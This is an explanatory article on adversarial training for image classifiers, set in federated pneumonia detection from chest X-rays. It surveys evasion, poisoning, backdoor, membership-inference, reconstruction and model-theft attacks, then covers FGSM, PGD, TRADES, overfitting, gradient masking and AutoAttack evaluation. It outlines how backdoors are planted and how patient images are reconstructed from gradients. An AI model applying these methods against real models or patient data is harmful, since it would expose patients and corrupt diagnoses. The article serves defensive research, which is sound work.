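# Adversarial training as a defence against malicious inputs, and its limits when combined with privacy protection and model compression

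## What attacks does a trained model face, and which does adversarial training address?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail, so that it copes better when an attacker supplies such inputs. The method began with image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST, lists it among three classes of defence that have proved resilient. An organisation worried about altered inputs often also has private data to protect, and may need a model small enough to run on cheap hardware.

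Medical imaging has all of these needs at once. Suppose a group of hospitals wants a classifier that flags pneumonia in chest X-rays. Few hospitals have enough images of their own. Privacy law in the United States and Europe puts strict conditions on moving patient records, so many institutions cannot or will not send theirs to a central store, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* explains. They can use federated learning instead. A server sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own X-rays, which stay at the hospital, and sends back the new weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. The server averages these weights and sends out the result for the next round.

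Such networks exist. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes one that links eight German university hospitals for heart CT scans. The systematic review *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* lists a 2022 study of COVID-19 diagnosis from chest X-rays at 42 American and European hospitals. Research on attacks, however, mostly uses simulations. In *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, Usynin, Klause and colleagues (2022) trained a pneumonia classifier with only two clients, one of them hostile, and combined adversarial training with privacy protection and compression.

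### Four attackers

An insurance fraudster could alter an X-ray of a healthy chest too slightly for a radiologist to notice, but enough to make a classifier report pneumonia. The altered image is an adversarial example, and feeding it to a trained model is an evasion attack. The attacker changes only the input, at test time, to get a wrong answer on that one image. Finding the right alteration is an optimisation problem, like training. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

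A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts the training data or the training process. A hostile hospital in the federation could do either, by adding doctored images to its own training set or by sending doctored weights to the server. It may want to ruin the classifier for everyone, which according to Vassilev and colleagues usually requires controlling a large share of the clients. It may want wrong answers only for a few chosen patients. Or it may plant a backdoor by pasting a small mark onto some pneumonia images and labelling them healthy, so that the shared model learns to associate the mark with health. The model then classifies any X-ray with the mark as healthy, but it handles all other images normally and so passes the usual checks. Usynin and colleagues simulated a hostile client that poisoned the training data with adversarial examples, which made up 10% to 40% of the training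 set.

In an inference attack, the attacker tries to learn facts about the patients without changing the model's answers. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training set, which can reveal a patient's diagnosis if the training set is a study of people with a rare disease. Training lowers the model's loss on the training images, so in a simple version of the attack, an attacker who already has the patient's X-ray checks whether the model's loss on it is suspiciously low. Model inversion reconstructs training data, or the typical features of a class, from the model. Other attacks infer a sensitive attribute of one patient, or a property of the whole data set, such as the share of patients from some group.

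Federated learning gives this attacker extra material, because weights travel in every round. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, separates passive attackers, who merely observe the updates, from active ones, who tamper with the shared model to learn about other participants' data. The passive kind is dangerous enough. Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, simulated 36 hospitals and a server whose operator runs the training correctly but inspects what arrives. From a hospital's update the operator obtains the gradient, the direction in which that hospital's images pushed the weights. The operator then

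- starts with an image of random noise and computes the gradient it would have produced;
- measures how far this is from the real gradient;
- adjusts the noise to bring the two closer, and repeats until they nearly match.

If the attack succeeds, it turns the noise into a patient's X-ray. Both network designs in the study were vulnerable, especially in the later stages of training, so keeping the images on site is not enough to keep them private.

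Model theft targets the classifier itself. A rival company might want the classifier without paying for the data and training. If the company has access to the model file, it can copy the weights. If it can only submit X-rays and read the answers, it can train its own model on those answers until the two perform about equally well. Vassilev and colleagues point out that theft is often a first step, since a thief with a good copy can prepare stronger attacks on the original.

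### What the attacker can see

How dangerous these attackers are depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target model's own weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be scores ("87% pneumonia") or bare labels. This is a weaker position, but the attacker can still make small changes to an input and observe how the output responds. Recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and might know its architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) but not its weights.

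In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks full access to the target model builds adversarial examples on another model, which they know fully, and reuses them on the target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

Every hospital in a federation receives the complete weights in every round, so a hostile one has white-box access without stealing anything. White-box attackers are probably rare for a commercial service that hides its model. Usynin and colleagues study two settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker targets the model that the federation has just trained. In the transfer setting, the attacker uses that model to prepare images for an attack on a similar model already in use elsewhere, which has the same architecture but different weights.

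Researchers also run white-box attacks on models whose weights no real attacker would have, to measure the worst case. A defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand less-informed ones, provided the test attack is strong.

### How much the attacker may change

Evasion is trivial if the attacker may change anything. Swap the healthy X-ray for one of a sick patient and the classifier will report pneumonia, correctly. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget r, the largest change that the attacker may make. All the images within distance r of the original form a ball around it, and Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes the attack as a search inside that ball. For a model f, an image x with correct label y, and a loss L, the attacker tries to

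maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Many papers write the budget as ε, the letter that differential privacy uses for something else.

A common budget is 8/255. An ordinary greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so this budget lets an attacker make each pixel up to 8 levels lighter or darker, about 3% of the range. The attacker can lighten some pixels and darken others, and can change all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, the size Ziegler and colleagues used.

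This reading assumes that distance means the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞). Another common measure, ℓ2, is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255 would allow the attacker to shift one pixel by 8 levels and leave the rest untouched, or to shift all 50,176 pixels by less than a twentieth of a level each. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure. Usynin and colleagues let their attacker take ten steps of at most 2/255 within a total of 8/255, and called this deliberately high because they regarded 2/255 as the frequent choice.

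Real attackers are not bound by these assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. Cropping can easily move an image far outside a ball of radius 8/255.

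### Differential privacy

Against inference attacks the standard protection is differential privacy. It is a property of the training procedure, which must include some randomness, and it limits how much the outcome can depend on any one record. Let M be the procedure, D a data set, and D′ the same data set with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

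Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget ε limits how much one patient's record can change the probability of an outcome, and δ is roughly the probability that more leaks out than ε permits. If both were zero, no record could affect the model, so it could learn nothing. Usynin and colleagues used three privacy settings. Leaving δ aside, a record can make an outcome at most about 5.5 times as likely as it would otherwise be at the strictest setting (ε = 1.7), and about 1,100 times as likely at the loosest (ε = 7.0). For the X-rays, they set δ to one in 10,000.

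These factors are easier to judge from the attacker's side. Someone who guesses whether a record was in the training set can make two mistakes, a false alarm (with probability P_FA) or a missed detection (P_MD). *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents the definition as a limit on both together:

e^ε · P_FA + P_MD ≥ 1 − δ.

An attacker who mistakes only one non-member in 100 for a member can identify at most 5 or 6 of every 100 true members at ε = 1.7. At ε = 7.0, the bound allows the same attacker to identify almost all of them. The bound covers the worst case, though, and actual leakage may be much smaller. This is partly why organisations accept large values of ε, such as the 19.61 used for the 2020 US census release.

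Stronger differential privacy makes results less accurate because a smaller ε requires more noise, according to NIST slides for practitioners. DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, adds this noise to the gradients during training. After training, nothing done to the model can weaken the privacy guarantee unless someone uses the private data again. But the guarantee covers only individual records. It does not cover model theft, and Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which it failed to stop attackers from inferring properties of groups within the training set.

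### Pruning and quantisation

Hospitals may also want a model that runs on modest equipment and is faster to send. Pruning removes weights from a network, typically those closest to zero, on the assumption that they affect its output least. The pruned network needs less storage and, on suitable hardware, less computation.

Quantisation keeps the weights but stores them with fewer bits, commonly as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This saves memory and computation but introduces small errors, because each weight is rounded to the nearest value the coarser format can represent.

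Both techniques change the model that an attacker faces, often after the defender has finished training and testing it, though neither is designed as a defence.

### Empirical and certified defences

Differential privacy is a certified defence, meaning that its protection has been proved, whereas the usual form of adversarial training is an empirical defence, which has only withstood the attacks that somebody tried. This difference matters a good deal when judging how far to trust a reported result. Cresswell points out that a failed membership inference attack does not show that a system is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. The same is true of evasion attacks. Vassilev and colleagues mention one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that broke 13 published defences, in each case with attacks designed for the defence in question.

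A certified defence against evasion proves, for a given image, that no change within a stated budget can alter the label the model gives it. Randomised smoothing does this by classifying many copies of the image with random noise added and returning the most frequent label. The proof usually covers ℓ2 changes, and only some test images receive one. Formal verification treats the network as a system of mathematical constraints and checks whether any image within the budget gets a different label. It takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large networks. If a hospital had a certificate for small ℓ2 changes to an X-ray, it would still have no guarantee for a cropped version.

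Adversarial training is designed to counter only one of the four attackers, the one who alters an image at test time. The common version is empirical, though certified variants exist. *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect the others (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), matches adversarial training with evasion, outlier removal with poisoning, watermarking with theft, and differential privacy with membership inference and data reconstruction. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss when each image has been altered to do the most damage the attacker's budget allows. This objective does not reward the model for hiding who was in the training set, and Usynin and colleagues write that the method "does not mitigate any inference attacks". It also does not check whether the training labels have been tampered with or make the model harder to copy.

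## How is adversarial training carried out?

Adversarial training runs an evasion attack on every training image and adjusts the weights to withstand it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this into a formula that most later work has kept. Write θ for the weights and δ for the attacker's change, with x, y and L as before. The trainer tries to

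minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner problem, inside the brackets, is the attacker's search within the ball for the highest loss. In the outer problem, the trainer adjusts the weights until even this worst loss is small. Every adjustment changes which alterations do the most damage, so the trainer has to run the attack repeatedly throughout training.

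If the worst loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change to it can fool the model. But finding the worst change for a neural network is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Trainers instead use an attack that finds a bad change and hope that no other change is much worse, so the defence is only empirical.

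### A linear example

For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means label +1 and a negative total means −1. Take the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), whose correct label is +1. The total is

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

This number is the margin, the distance by which the classifier gets the input right. Suppose the attacker may change each value by up to r = 0.2. The most damaging change lowers the values with positive weights and raises the value with the negative weight, each by the full 0.2. The margin then falls by r times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. The altered input is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), its total is −0.1, and the label flips.

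With the weights (1, −0.2, 0.2), the margin on the original input is only 0.34, but the attacker can now remove at most 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, so a margin of 0.06 remains and the label does not change. The smallest change per value that flips the label is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 0.17 for the first classifier and 0.24 for the second. Shrinking all the weights equally would not increase this ratio, because halving every weight halves both the margin and the amount the attacker can remove.

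The second classifier's robustness can make it less accurate on unaltered inputs. Suppose a genuine input with label −1 has the values (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), the same as the attacked input above. The first classifier outputs −0.1 and classifies it correctly, but the second outputs 0.06 and misclassifies it. No training method could avoid this, because the two genuine inputs have different labels but are close enough for the attacker to turn one into the other. A classifier that gives the first input's label to everything within 0.2 of it must misclassify the other input.

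Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) built a data set on this principle in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its inputs are points on a line, and the labels alternate in stripes as wide as the budget. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on clean data, but an attacker can flip its answer on any input. One that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker cannot raise its error rate.

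Robustness can also reduce accuracy when no two classes lie so close together. For example, an input value might lean towards the correct label by 0.1 on average, and an attacker who can change it by up to 0.2 can make it lean by 0.1 the other way. Many such weak clues together help the classifier on clean data, but under attack they all work against it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model with one strong clue and many weak ones, in which adversarial training sets the weights of the weak clues to zero.

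### From a single step to PGD

In the example, the damage was the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays the same size. An X-ray gives the attacker tens of thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for this to explain their weakness too. They turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

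x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction, regardless of how steeply the loss rises, and needs only one gradient calculation. Earlier researchers had trained on adversarial examples, but they produced each one with a slow optimisation procedure, which made large experiments impractical.

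Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, because random changes mostly cancel out instead of pushing in one direction. The error rate on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to about 0.78% with a larger network, so robustness did not reduce clean accuracy on this easy task.

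Later evidence has challenged the linear explanation. A modern network is made of many linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces, and that a network has more kinks in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The linear example still illustrates the attacker's aim well, but it doesn't reliably predict whether one large step will achieve it, because the gradient may change along the way.

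Attacks that take several smaller steps deal with this by recalculating the gradient after each one, and they defeated the early FGSM-trained models. The version that Mądry and colleagues adopted is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, it climbs the loss. For a budget r and a step size α, it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −r and r to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image, and move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
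3. Wherever a pixel is now more than r from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. A random start might put the pixel at 105. If the next two gradient steps lighten the pixel, it moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108, the highest value allowed.

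PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a much higher one might exist elsewhere in the ball. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a model trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. The experiment makes this plausible but, as they acknowledge, cannot rule out an isolated higher maximum.

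### The training loop and its cost

Each step of PGD training takes a small batch of images, runs the attack on each one against the current weights, and computes the loss on the altered images. It then adjusts the weights once to reduce that loss before moving to the next batch. When an image comes up again, the attack starts from scratch. Danskin's theorem shows that adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the worst-case image also reduces the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not quite hold here, because a network's loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates its maximum. The loss still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

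Ordinary training needs one gradient pass per image to update the weights. Each PGD step adds another, so seven-step PGD needs eight passes and single-step training needs two. Timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) roughly match this fourfold difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one epoch (a full run through the 50,000 training images) took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with a single step.

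They also timed "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same pass and reuses each batch several times. An epoch took 13 seconds, but it needed 80 epochs compared with 10 for PGD, so the total time was about the same.

All this extra computation happens during training. The finished model runs as fast as any other of its size, which is an advantage over randomised smoothing.

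Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10, using seven attack steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 45.8%.

### TRADES

PGD training does not let the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that does, called TRADES. They start from the fact that an attack can succeed on an image in two ways. Either the model already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the image right but the image lies so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change pushes it across. The robust error is the sum of these two errors, and TRADES has a term for each:

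minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the attacker can move the model's output from its output on the clean image, regardless of the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. If it is very large, a classifier that gives every image the same label minimises the total loss.

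Zhang and colleagues varied this factor on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network (ResNet-18) and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the factor rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about four points and raises robust accuracy by 18, whereas raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by five points and raises robust accuracy by six. On MNIST, an easier task, the same range of settings lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

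With a larger network, TRADES reached a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% and 47.0% under the same attack. Much of the gain in robust accuracy, which at first seemed to come from the method, turned out to have another cause, described below under robust overfitting.

### Why single-step training suddenly fails

Because PGD is slow, researchers kept returning to single-step training. Wong and colleagues found that it could work if FGSM started from a random point in the ball instead of from the clean image. Together with general tricks for fast training, this gave a robust accuracy of 45% on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. PGD training with the same tricks took 17 minutes to reach the same accuracy. In their results, PGD training reached 50.7% when it ran for longer, against 46.1% for the best single-step version, although they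 describe the two methods as equally effective.

The method is also sensitive to the starting point and step size. In these experiments, FGSM training from the clean image ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. A random start raised this to 44.0%, and a step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%, but with a step of 16/255 it fell back to 0.00%. Clean accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% in all four cases, so it would not have revealed the failure on its own. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

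Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this collapse during training. Around epoch 23, accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy against PGD, a slightly stronger attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. The cause was a loss of local linearity. Before the collapse, the gradient at the clean image predicted reasonably well how the loss changed throughout the ball around it. Afterwards, the loss surface was so curved that the gradient pointed towards harmless changes. FGSM therefore produced easy examples, and training on them did not restore robustness. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients steer an attack away from the changes that would fool the model.

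Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposes the model to more varied changes. FGSM from the clean image always moves each pixel by the full budget, so the model never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to move every pixel by the full budget as well. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety was not essential. They argue instead that a random start makes the total change smaller on average, and that the gradient is a better guide over short distances. In support of this, FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random-start version when both used early stopping (45.4% and 45.6%).

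*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start helps the model recover after a collapse has begun. In one experiment, the model was trained using FGSM from the clean image, with a few batches of PGD training whenever it collapsed. It collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. This shows that recovery is enough to rescue single-step training, but it does not contradict the evidence that shorter steps make a collapse less likely.

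On either account, a random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it worked up to a budget of 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. The six-minute run by Wong and colleagues lasted only 15 epochs, which may be part of the reason it succeeded.

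Two remedies go further. Stopping training just before the collapse saves some robustness, but at a budget of 16/255, robustness was only 22.2% for random-start FGSM, against 30.7% for ten-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalises differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This keeps the loss surface close to linear, and it prevented the collapse even at large budgets.

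### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also overfit, though more slowly. In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments). It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust accuracy on the training images was still rising.

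This robust overfitting differs from the collapse of single-step training, in which the attack used in training stops working. In robust overfitting the attack still works, but the robustness that the model learns on its training images no longer carries over to other images. Rice and colleagues found the effect on four image collections and with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. It was worst on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where robust accuracy with a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

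The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that did best under attack on held-out images. Goodfellow and colleagues chose their stopping point this way in 2014. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this purpose and reached a robust accuracy of 53.1% with a mid-sized network. Picking the best version with the test images, which would be cheating, gave 53.3%. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, masking out parts of images, and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better than early stopping.

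The finding changed how the progress since 2017 looked. The published 56.6% for TRADES came from a model saved before the end of training, and when Rice and colleagues continued training, the figure fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same attack. TRADES is still useful for adjusting the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but its apparent lead in robustness came largely from when training stopped. Comparing two training methods is therefore of little use unless both have the same chance to stop at their best point.

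### Larger models and more data

A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, because it must separate the whole balls around the data points and not just the points themselves. A straight line may separate the points but not the balls. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could learn the MNIST digits by ordinary training, but assigned every image to the same class under PGD training. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. Rice and colleagues likewise found that wider networks were more robust on new images, even though networks of every width they tested suffered from robust overfitting. This need for larger networks conflicts with the aim of compressing the model later.

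Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training, but experts need not label the extra images. In one approach, an ordinary classifier labels unlabelled images, and adversarial training treats these pseudo-labels as correct. TRADES suits this well because its second term does not involve the correct label. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images to CIFAR-10, ten times the size of the original training set. Combined with early stopping, this raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%, and it was the only technique they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. Without early stopping, the average was 52.9%, because robust accuracy varied widely between epochs.

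Where even unlabelled images are scarce, researchers have used synthetic ones from generative models. Lee and colleagues cite such work among the main recent efforts to close the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. A hospital that added unlabelled or synthetic X-rays would need to know whether they resemble those of its own patients, a practical question that does not arise with CIFAR-10.

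### Hard examples and memorisation

Lee and colleagues argue that more data is not always better. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often models misclassified them during training, then trained two models with PGD, one on all 50,000 images and one without the 5,000 hardest. Under attack, the first model classified up to 100% of those 5,000 images correctly and the second classified 0%. When they left out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the model still recognised many of them. Evidently, a model can apply what it learns from other images to easy ones, but it can fit the hardest only by memorising their labels. This memorisation also matters for privacy because it may help membership inference.

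Another experiment used only 10,000 images for training, either the easiest or the hardest. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 78.5% for the easiest images and 77.6% for the hardest. With PGD training, robust accuracy was 39.6% for the easiest images and 8.7% for the hardest, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%, so the model does learn something from the hard images, but mostly fragile clues that an attacker can reverse. Lee and colleagues support this with a proof that adding hard examples always reduces robustness. The proof assumes that hard examples contain no robust clues, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

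Nobody knows in advance how many images to remove, and removing more than about a fifth of the data reduces the benefit. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but soften the labels of the hard ones. The training target is normally 100% for the correct class and 0% for the rest. Their method lowers the 100% in proportion to the image's difficulty, which weakens the pressure to memorise that image. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.0% with PGD training and from 54.1% to 55.2% with TRADES, while clean accuracy barely changed.

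These figures come from a strong adaptive attack. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the method appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under ordinary PGD. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 42.0%.

### Attempts to reconcile clean and robust accuracy

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied a different group of images, which the model classifies correctly but an attacker could get misclassified with a tenth of the usual budget. Some earlier researchers gave these boundary images extra weight in training, while others attacked them more gently. Wang and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with the attack on boundary images cut to a tenth of the budget or removed. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable setting. When they made the same cuts for all the other images, robustness fell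 sharply. Full-strength attacks on boundary images thus seem to complicate the boundary between classes without making the model more robust.

The RAAT method uses a small fixed perturbation for boundary images and adds a term to the loss. For each training image, it makes two ordinary variants, for example by cropping or flipping, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked variants into one image. The model is trained so that its output for this image matches the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked variants. This is meant to make the model's internal representation change gradually as the input changes, as long as the label stays the same. Standard adversarial training instead pushes the model to treat all versions of an image alike.

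The gains are consistent but small. The results below are averages of three runs at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Data and network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| | TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| | RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD training | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| | TRADES | 85.4% | 51.9% |
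| | RAAT | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD training | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| | TRADES | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| | RAAT | 58.5% | 25.7% |

With the smaller network, RAAT achieves higher clean and robust accuracy than both PGD training and TRADES. With the larger network, it matches the clean accuracy of PGD training and nearly matches the robust accuracy of TRADES, so a trainer no longer has to choose between them. But its clean accuracy of 87.5% is almost the same as the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a similar wide network in 2017, so most of the eight points that network lost to adversarial training are still missing.

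## How is its robustness measured, and how strong is it now?

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers can't try every such change, so they run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more mistakes, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

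In the documentation of *RobustBench*, their public benchmark of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example using 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained model classified 46 of them correctly. PGD with a budget of 8/255 left 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58%. Two stronger attacks, run one after the other, left 27 and then 26, or 52%. Running a weaker attack afterwards could not raise the figure, because an image counts as misclassified once any attack has succeeded on it. For people who design attacks, a lower robust accuracy is a better result, as in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which tests a new attack on RobustBench models.

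### Gradient masking

The stronger attacks lowered the figure by six points in this example, but gradient masking can make almost the whole figure false. If a network gives an image scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes, it converts them into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Multiplying all its scores by 100 keeps the classes in the same order on every image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of the top class is now so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to 1, which makes the loss and its gradient zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the network looks almost as accurate under attack as on clean images.

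Defences have also masked their gradients in less obvious ways, often without their designers noticing. Some put a step with no useful gradient in front of the classifier, such as rounding the pixel values. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes each time, or run a long optimisation loop on every input. An attacker can get around all of these. For example, the attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth function when computing the gradient, and can average over many runs to remove most of the randomness.

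Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) to examine nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

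PGD training is regarded as the leading empirical defence more because it has withstood attacks than because of its scores, which were modest. Other defences have continued to fail. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), empirical defences that did not use adversarial training were all eventually broken. RobustBench lists a 2020 defence with a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a robust accuracy of 0.3%.

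### AutoAttack

For years, researchers tested their own defences with attacks of their own choosing, and a badly tuned attack could make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published in 2020, removed most of this freedom. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD-CE is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with large steps, and halves them and returns to the best point so far when progress stalls. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in training.
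- APGD-DLR works the same way but uses a loss that rescaling cannot hide. It divides the correct class's lead over the best wrong class by the gap between the first and third scores. For the network above this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and it is still 0.5 after multiplying the scores by 100.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the nearest boundary between classes as flat, moves the image towards it, and repeats.
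- Square uses no gradients. It recolours randomly placed square patches and keeps each change that brings the model closer to a mistake.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that masked gradients are unlikely to make every attack in the set fail, because Square needs only the model's outputs. The survey *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found many of the published robustness figures too high by over ten percentage points.

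Adversarially trained models lost less accuracy in this test. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% against PGD in 2017 and scores 44.0% on RobustBench. TRADES fell from 56.6% to 53.1%. PGD training with early stopping, for which Rice and colleagues reported about 58%, fell to 53.4%, so the two methods are now almost level. However, *Auto-ART* cites later work that found masking in TRADES under certain settings.

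### Attacks designed for one defence

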